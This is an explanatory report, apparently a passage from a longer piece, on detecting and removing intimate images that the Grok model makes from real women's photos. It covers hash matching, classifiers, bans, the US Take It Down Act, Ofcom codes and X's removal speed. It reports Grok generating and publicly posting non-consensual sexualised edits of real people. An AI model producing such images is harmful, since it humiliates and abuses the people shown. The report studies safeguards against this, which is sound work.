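A woman who finds an image that Grok made from her holiday photo can report the post, but the image normally stays up until X decides whether to remove it. X would usually notify her if Grok posted the image in a reply under her own photo, but not if a stranger uploaded a copy elsewhere on the site. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* describes women who feel they have to trawl the internet for pictures of themselves.

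Whoever handles the report then has to judge the picture, which is hard. In Fontana and colleagues' study, three researchers labelled the same 200 Grok conversations under the same instructions. Their agreement scored about 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They differed over whether a picture was intimate and whether it showed the same real person as the original photo. The researchers could usually see the user's request, while a moderator looking at an uploaded copy may have only the picture.

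### Why hash matching misses the first copy

Hash matching needs less judgment because it looks for pictures already on a list. Software turns each picture into a short string of digits, its hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters the file even slightly, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. PDQ, a perceptual method released by Meta, produces a hash of 256 ones and zeros, and two pictures normally count as a match if no more than 31 of these differ. A higher limit would catch more altered copies, but also more pictures that merely look alike.

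When Grok posts its picture of the woman, the post stays up because the picture is only seconds old and no list contains its hash. Once somebody has reported the picture and its hash is on the list, the software can block later uploads of the same picture or a similar version. If a second stranger asks Grok for the same edit, the model will produce a somewhat different picture, which may not match the first. Adding the original holiday photo's hash to the list would catch some of these edits, but it would also catch the innocent photo.

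The best-known list for adults is StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL. A person hashes the picture on their own device and submits only the hash, so nobody else sees the picture. This works well when someone threatens to post a picture, because a woman can list it before her former partner posts it. But she needs a copy of the picture, so the list can't help someone who has only heard that a fake exists.

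X could detect and remove Grok's pictures more effectively than ordinary uploads. It could hash every picture as Grok makes it, and if a moderator later judged one abusive, X could search for all its copies at once. There is no public sign that X does this.

### Classifiers for new pictures

A classifier can assess a picture that isn't on any list, but abusive pictures are so rare among uploads that most of its alarms can be false. Suppose, for illustration, that users upload a million pictures and 100 are abusive. A classifier that catches 99% of the abusive pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the others will find 99 and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 will be correct.

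Suppose that the million pictures all come from Grok and that 3% are abusive, roughly the share that Fontana and colleagues found in public conversations. The same classifier would find 29,700 abusive pictures and wrongly flag 9,700 others, so about three-quarters of its flags would be correct. Checking Grok's output is therefore far more practical than checking every upload to X.

Classifiers are better suited to detecting CSAM than non-consensual intimate images of adults, because they cannot determine whether an adult consented. Consent is irrelevant when the subject is a child, although the classifier still has to estimate the subject's age.

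### Limits on spread and bans on accounts

A platform that is unsure about a picture can keep it out of recommendations or switch off reposting until a moderator has reviewed it. If the picture turns out to be lawful, the user loses some hours of attention but keeps the post. On X, posts stay eligible for recommendation until its systems flag them, so this measure helps only once a picture has been detected. For Grok's pictures, X could instead hold each one until a check clears it.

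Bans could probably have prevented a good deal of the abuse that continued after January. The 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from 839 users. Most appeared only once, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20%, or about 34 cases each in 37 days.

If X had banned every user immediately after their first case in the sample, 839 cases would have remained, 45% fewer. Those bans would have come too late to protect the person in each user's first picture. The real reduction could be larger, since the sample included only part of Grok's public activity and must have missed some repeat requests. It could also be smaller, because a banned user can open another account.

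The figures for the nine busiest users suggest that X was slow to suspend even persistent abusers, at least when the pictures showed adults. Some of the nine might have been editing pictures of themselves, but only 57 of the 1,526 requests were worded as if the user was the person in the picture.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the law. According to the FTC (2026), the requirement covers real pictures and "digital forgeries", including those made with AI, and platforms must also remove "known identical copies". It applies regardless of who made the picture, so X must also remove reported intimate images that Grok posts.

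The person shown in a picture, or someone acting for them, can request its removal. The request must identify the picture well enough for the platform to find it, state in good faith that the person shown did not consent to its publication, and include a signature and contact details. A platform that misses the deadline risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Ignoring 100 requests could cost a platform $5.3 million if each counted as one violation.

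The Act requires a platform to make "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies of a picture, but it does not define that phrase, and a cropped picture is arguably not identical to the original. A platform that searched only for exact copies might therefore comply while leaving slightly altered ones online.

Enforcement has so far concentrated on small companies. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 providers of nudification tools that appeared to have no process for removal requests. The letters were not a formal determination that anyone had broken the law. They address a minor part of the problem, because users of these tools can download the pictures and spread them elsewhere, where the provider cannot remove them. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by the campaign group NCOSE, reports the first seizures of web domains under the Act.

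The FTC does not appear to have announced a penalty against any large social platform. In September it asked people to report platforms that had missed the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). According to The Record, it has also advised companies to give each request an identifying number and to share hashes of images of minors with NCMEC and hashes of images of adults with StopNCII. The identifying number would help a victim prove when the 48 hours began.

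### Ofcom's measures of September and November 2026

Ofcom's codes of practice recommend ways for platforms to meet their duties under the Online Safety Act, but a platform may use other methods if they work equally well. Since 30 September 2026, the codes have recommended hash matching for intimate images. The measure applies to services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they mainly host pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly British users. It also applies to large services at medium risk.

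Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) set out the procedure:

1. The platform checks new public posts before British users can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards. It checks older posts within a reasonable time.
2. If a picture matches a hash that nobody has verified, the platform reviews it the first time this happens.
3. For later matches, the platform may remove the picture without a review if it has enough confidence in the software.
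4. When the platform learns of an abusive picture that is on none of its lists, it takes reasonable steps to have the hash added.

Reviewing first matches is a sensible safeguard for StopNCII's list, because without it someone could submit the hash of an embarrassing but lawful news photo and have platforms delete it everywhere. The American law has no equivalent check, and it protects platforms from liability for removing lawful pictures in good faith.

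Adding new hashes is the most important step for Grok's pictures, since a new picture will not be on any list. The measure expressly covers pictures that users generate on a service, but only public ones. The content must also amount to the crime of sharing an intimate image or threatening to share one, so the measure does not cover a picture that someone makes and keeps.

X is probably covered, but this depends partly on how it rates its own risk. Its European reports show that one generous judgment about its safeguards can lower a risk rating.

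Ofcom started an enforcement programme on 9 September, focusing on pornography and messaging services. By 26 October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked access from Britain. Ofcom has not announced a case against X under the new measure.

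Britain has also changed the law to require removal within 48 hours of a report. Ofcom promised to consult on the matching changes to its codes by the end of 2026.

The CSAM rules that Ofcom finalised on 16 November go further. Large platforms will have to look for material not previously seen or hashed, but only in what users share publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Every platform that hosts users' content will have to permanently ban adults who share CSAM or groom children, with exceptions for victims, among others. Pornography sites will also have to use hash matching against CSAM (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*). The rules should take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

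This duty to find new material is Ofcom's first measure that could catch the first copy of a picture from Grok, but it will protect only children. According to Martin, Ofcom does not yet trust automated detection enough to require it for other kinds of harm, and will consult on those next year. Women still have to find and report new pictures of themselves.

### How quickly X has removed reported images

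The clearest test of X's reporting system is more than two years old. In 2024, Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-made nude images on X and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. Within 25 hours, X had removed all the images reported for copyright infringement, but after more than three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

A difference of 25 to nothing is too large to be explained by chance, even in a sample of only fifty images. Allowing for the small sample, X was probably removing fewer than one in seven of the images reported as non-consensual nudity. The most likely explanation is that under American copyright law, a platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from damages, while in 2024 no federal law set a deadline for removing intimate images. X evidently could remove pictures within about a day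 when delay could cost it money.

However, copyright is a poor substitute for a proper reporting system. The copyright in a photo usually belongs to whoever took it, so if a friend took the holiday photo, the friend would have to complain. A copyright notice also requires contact details, which can reach the person who posted the picture.

The Take It Down Act introduced a 48-hour legal deadline for removing intimate images, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the audit since. A repeat would be fairly simple to run with adult volunteers who agreed to post and report pictures of themselves, and it would show whether X now meets the deadline. Until then, the 2024 result is good evidence of what X did before the deadline, but only weak evidence of its current practice.

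More recent research gives only indirect evidence about removal. According to Fontana and colleagues, a 2026 study by Qiwei and colleagues of how victims report intimate images found that platforms' processes are often opaque, hostile and ineffective. Fontana and colleagues' data put a loose upper limit on how much X removed. They could still retrieve the images in all 1,526 confirmed cases, but not in 1,436 other conversations. Even if all the missing images were abusive and X removed every one, that would be less than half of the combined total. Most of the missing images were probably harmless, so the true share was probably much lower. The calculation gives little information about how quickly X removed images, because the study does not report how soon after posting the researchers fetched them. It may also miss some deleted posts, since CCDH found that images could stay available at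 their direct web addresses after a post was gone.

In its *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse, Ofcom judged hash matching effective and expected wider use to "materially reduce" the abuse on these services. That is plausible for copies of known pictures, but it is hard to test with platforms' own figures, because the number of matches does not show how many abusive pictures a platform missed. X had admitted before the episode that it did not search for non-consensual nudity, and eSafety had a similar complaint about CSAM.

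The South Carolina woman who is suing xAI says that X at first refused to remove a picture Grok made of her in a bikini, and that it stayed up for three days. In Jess Asato's case, the company says it removed the images that broke its terms, so X's own rules determined which ones stayed up.

The new deadline might not have helped either woman, because the American law probably doesn't cover a picture of someone in a bikini. Many of the later pictures would also fall outside the law. In one of Fontana and colleagues' examples, the user asked Grok to open the top two buttons of a shirt. Such an edit can humiliate the person shown without meeting the law's definition of an intimate image.

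### Refusal and removal compared

A simple model shows how the two kinds of safeguard differ:

harm from spread = requests × share not refused × share posted × average views before removal

The model uses views as a rough measure of harm, though one view by an employer may do more damage than a hundred by strangers. Safeguards in the generator reduce the second factor, and faster removal reduces the fourth.

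If users make 10,000 abusive requests and the generator fails to refuse 20% of them, it produces 2,000 pictures. If users post half of those, and each gets 300 views before the platform removes it after 48 hours, the pictures get 300,000 views in total. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe X.

A picture on a social feed usually gets most of its views early rather than at a steady rate, so halving the removal time usually cuts the views by less than half. The last row of the table assumes that the rate of new views halves every six hours.

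| Case | Pictures made | Pictures posted | Views per posted picture | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300,000 |
| Generator fails to refuse 10%, not 20% | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 150,000 |
| Removal after 24 hours, steady views | 2,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 150,000 |
| Removal after 24 hours, mostly early views | 2,000 | 1,000 | 282 | 282,000 |

When a picture gets most of its views early, cutting the removal time from 48 hours to 24 would prevent only about 6% of views, while cutting it from six hours to three would prevent about 41%. A 48-hour deadline may therefore do little to reduce early views, but it still matters to a woman whose picture would otherwise stay online for years.

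The table somewhat overstates the benefit of refusal, because people who get a refusal can try again. If every user made up to three independent attempts, halving the failure rate from 20% to 10% would reduce the share who got a picture from 49% to 27%. That reduction of about 44% is still far more than the 6% from faster removal.

X could also reduce the share of generated pictures that get posted, which neither refusal nor removal affects. That share is 100% for requests made to the Grok account, because it posts its pictures as public replies. If Grok showed users the picture privately first and only half of them published it, the views would halve.

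The comparison changes once people upload pictures from elsewhere. If they add 1,000 pictures made with downloaded software, each with 300 views, the starting total doubles to 600,000. Halving Grok's failure rate now prevents only a quarter of the views, because it has no effect on the uploads. Halving the removal time affects both groups and prevents half of the views if they arrive steadily. If most views come early, it still prevents only 6%, so for uploads the platform needs to act before the picture appears. Hash matching can do that for known pictures by blocking the upload.

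Moderators can't remove pictures that users never post. In the starting example, 1,000 of the 2,000 pictures stay on users' devices and never appear on the platform. The plaintiff who says her stepfather used Grok to make abusive images of her would have gained nothing from a faster reporting system on X if he never posted them there. Only a refusal by the generator could have prevented those images.
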